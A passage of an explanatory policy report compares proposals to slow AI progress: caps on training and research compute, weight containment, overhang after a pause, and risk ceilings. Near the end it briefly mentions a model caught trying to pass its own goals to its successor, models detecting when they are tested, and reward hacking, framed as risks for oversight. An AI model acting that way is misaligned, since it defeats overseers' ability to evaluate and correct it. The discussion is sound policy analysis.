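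For this reason, the agreement also restricts research that would make general-purpose models more capable or make scattered training easier. Barnett thinks governments would need some such restriction to hold back AI for more than a few months. Officials could regularly interview researchers about their work. Few people can currently advance the frontier, so a secret programme that recruited them might also attract attention. Neither safeguard would help much once AI systems could do the research themselves.

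Governments could also lower the limit as methods improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving an expert panel that job. The panel would run a broad set of capability tests and adjust the limit whenever a model matched an earlier one with less compute. The limit would include a large safety margin because such tests are imprecise. But the panel could react only after someone had found a better method, and the clusters that inspectors must watch would keep getting smaller.

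The monitoring technology isn't ready. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026) expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres resume serving customers while the pause continued.

### Why a finished model is harder to contain

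A leading developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a model, but a single small cluster can run it. The chips used in a 100,000-chip training run could be split into 12,500 clusters of eight. A government that wanted to stop people from using a dangerous model would have to monitor every cluster that could run it, including many that a limit on training would not need to cover.

Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because nobody could prove that every copy was gone. Barnett notes that the parameters of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training creates many copies, since developers spread the model over thousands of chips and save it repeatedly. A developer could also keep a copy much more easily than an outsider could steal one.

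Barnett classes creating a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, whereas inspectors could recover from a failure in hardware monitoring. The difference matters most for models that can automate AI research, because someone with a stolen copy could use it to find more efficient training methods without a large training run. METR thinks Anthropic's models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, which suggests that limiting training alone may not work for much longer.

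### How much compute new methods need

If researchers need a lot of compute to find better methods, a cap on research compute would keep every other limit effective for longer. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much they need, using 36 pretraining innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations in all the experiments in the paper that introduced it and recorded the speed of the hardware.

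Some of the most important ideas in AI took very little compute. The experiments in the original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight chips. Eight H100s at full speed could repeat them in under an hour and a half.

Barnett then counted how many of the 36 innovations would have fitted under various caps. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would still have allowed about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone probably would not slow progress in methods dramatically, and that American export controls probably have not slowed it much in rival countries.

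The effect of a cap also depends on whether it restricts total operations or the number of chips. Nine of the innovations needed almost no operations in total, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers could test them without training a whole model. One of these, ZeRO, helps developers spread training over many chips. Its inventors used hardware as fast as about 50 H100s, but only briefly, so a cap of eight chips would have blocked the work even though a cap on total operations would have allowed it.

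The study could be wrong in either direction. It counts published experiments but leaves out failed ones and later tests of whether an idea still helps in much larger models. It also leaves out secret methods at companies such as OpenAI and all work on RL. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would use less compute by running smaller experiments and abandoning weak ideas sooner. Barnett also did not measure how much each innovation improved efficiency, so half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress.

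Research also requires more compute each year. Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, the number needed grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, a typical one would take 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and the typical hardware would be as fast as 1,000 H100s. A fixed cap on experiments would therefore restrict research more each year, unlike a fixed cap on training runs, which allows more capability over time.

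Some improvements might also go unnoticed under a cap. When Gundlach and colleagues (2025) compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the Transformer's advantage in small experiments was only a fraction of its advantage at larger scale.

These findings matter for the estimate of a year's delay. If most useful methods needed as little compute as the less compute-intensive half of Barnett's list, a company with a 15% research share would lose less speed than the AI Futures Project's figures imply. But the leading companies use most of their compute for experiments even though customers would pay for it, so they must expect the experiments to be very valuable. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a shortage of compute as the best objection to the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself through better methods alone, but predicts that the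 shortage will matter only in the late stages.

### What happens when the limit ends

A cap might only delay progress, which would then come all at once. While the cap lasts, companies may accumulate chips they can't use for training and methods they can't try at full scale. If the cap ends or someone breaks it, they can use the chips and methods together.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* contrasts two simple models of a pause. In one, progress resumes at its old rate, so a one-year pause delays every later model by a year. In the other, developers quickly catch up to where they would have been, so later models are barely delayed. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between. The length of the delay depends largely on whether a company can do a far larger training run at short notice and get the full benefit from it without the practice of the runs in between.

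Forethought applies the objection to Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China. Plan A would pause progress in methods from about 2030 but let countries keep building data centres.

| Year in which the deal fails | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of the intelligence explosion | One that would have taken a year takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | About 100 times | About 25 times | About two weeks |
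| 2040 | About 10,000 times | About 600 times | Less than a day |

The speeds in the table use the same fivefold rule as the estimate for the 15% cap, extrapolated across a 10,000-fold change in compute, so the last row is very uncertain. Under Plan A, companies would also publish their new algorithms, and an international body would ban the dangerous ones. A country that broke the deal could start using all the banned algorithms at once.

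How much this matters depends on what would happen without a deal. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion is almost certain to be disastrous anyway, making it faster adds little danger. But a shortage of compute might have prevented the explosion, in which case a deal that let compute grow could create the danger it was meant to avoid.

The AI Futures Project anticipated the problem and proposed what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working without regular permission from the other.

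Forethought doubts that this would work. Inspectors might need several days to detect a violation, and by then the intelligence explosion could be over. The country that detected it might also hesitate, because it would lose its own data centres if it carried out the threat. The fear of retaliation that stops each side from attacking in a nuclear standoff would here discourage the attack that is supposed to enforce the deal.

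Forethought leans towards the opposite plan of halting construction of chips and data centres while letting methods improve slowly. This would leave less unused compute available for a sudden jump in capability. Changing course would also be easier, since a country can build more data centres later but is unlikely to agree to destroy those it has. But better methods can leak to secret projects more easily than chips can, and larger models that reason in readable text may be safer than smaller, more efficient ones whose reasoning people can't follow.

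Lifland proposes slowing research as well as training. If a rule delays only the training runs, researchers keep finding methods that nobody has used yet, and a rival could steal them. Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining its next model while research continued has this weakness on a small scale. A cap on research compute would let fewer unused methods build up.

Progress could still jump when the 15% cap ended. The company in Larsen and Dean's example could raise its research compute 4.3-fold as soon as the cap ended by taking chips away from customers, which might make progress almost three times as fast. That jump is much smaller than the ones Forethought fears from Plan A, and the company would lose revenue by diverting the chips. A regulator could soften the jump further by raising the permitted share in steps.

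### What would loosen each limit

The proposals of 2026 restrict different things, and they also differ in what a company would have to do before it could go further.

| Proposal | What it limits | What would loosen the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Larsen and Dean | Capability research, to 15% of a company's compute | No automatic condition; the year is for preparing a longer-lasting policy |
| AI Futures Project, compute minimums | Capability research, by reserving 70% of compute for customers and 25% for open safety research | Measurements of how fast capabilities are growing |
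| AI Futures Project, risk ceiling | The risk a company creates, as outside assessors estimate it | Evidence that the company's work has become safer |
| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs, and research that would undermine the limit | No condition in Barnett's outline |
| Pachocki | Pretraining loss, alongside other indicators | Better monitoring of models |
| Kaplan | Capability, judged by scores, tests and evaluators inside the company | Possibly the evaluators' findings |
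| IFP | Automated research that passes agreed danger thresholds | Safety research and stronger defences |

Pachocki's limit on loss would still apply to a company that reached that loss with a fiftieth of the usual operations, whereas a limit in FLOP might not. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by thezvi, thinks loss is a better basis for pacing than compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. But a company that hit the loss limit could keep improving the model through RL, as OpenAI did with o3. Kaplan's mix of capability scores, tests and embedded evaluators would count those gains, though regulators would have a more complicated measure to enforce.

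IFP proposes that officials identify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them, before the government tries to slow any of it. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute into customer services, new applications or safety work. Until then, IFP recommends 23 preparatory measures, including a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. These measures should be worth having even if automated research turns out to be harmless. IFP also worries that an unprepared government would respond to a crisis with a crude measure, such as a ban on data centres.

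Waiting for a threshold could fail because people may not recognise it in time. Barnett argues that there are no reliable warning signs before governments lose the ability to restrain AI, so he recommends acting early. The measures he wants now are still close to IFP's, mainly tracking chips, developing monitoring technology and requiring companies to report what their models can do. Lifland wants companies to start slowing down as soon as possible. The AI Futures Project's staff disagreed in August about whether aggressive limits would already do much good.

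None of these limits directly changes what a model learns to pursue, but some would give companies a reason to change it. Under a 15% cap, a company's only gain from repairing a flawed reward is a better model. Pachocki's proposal would bar a company from building a stronger model until it could monitor one properly. The August compute minimums would instead require companies to devote compute to safety research. A company that now uses 4% of its compute for research other than capabilities would have to put about six times as much into open safety work.

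The risk ceiling links permission to safety most closely. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that each company's work leads to an irreversible AI takeover, and the company would have to keep that chance below, for example, 1% a month. A company could do this by slowing down, choosing a less efficient design that people can monitor more easily, or withdrawing a model that it had caught trying to pass its own goals to its successor. The example ceiling is extremely high, since three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would together reach about 40% in 17 months. The AI Futures Project compares this with an estimated 75% if development went ahead at full speed.

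Such risk estimates would be hard to trust. METR's published reviews give no numerical probability of catastrophe, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested. A rule that relaxes when a company appears safe would reward it for appearing safe, much as a flawed reward trains a model to satisfy its grader. The AI Futures Project expects companies to pressure the assessors and warns that a hostile government could use subjective judgements to punish companies it dislikes. It recommends starting with the limits that are simplest to check and adding risk ceilings only after the assessors have had time to prepare.
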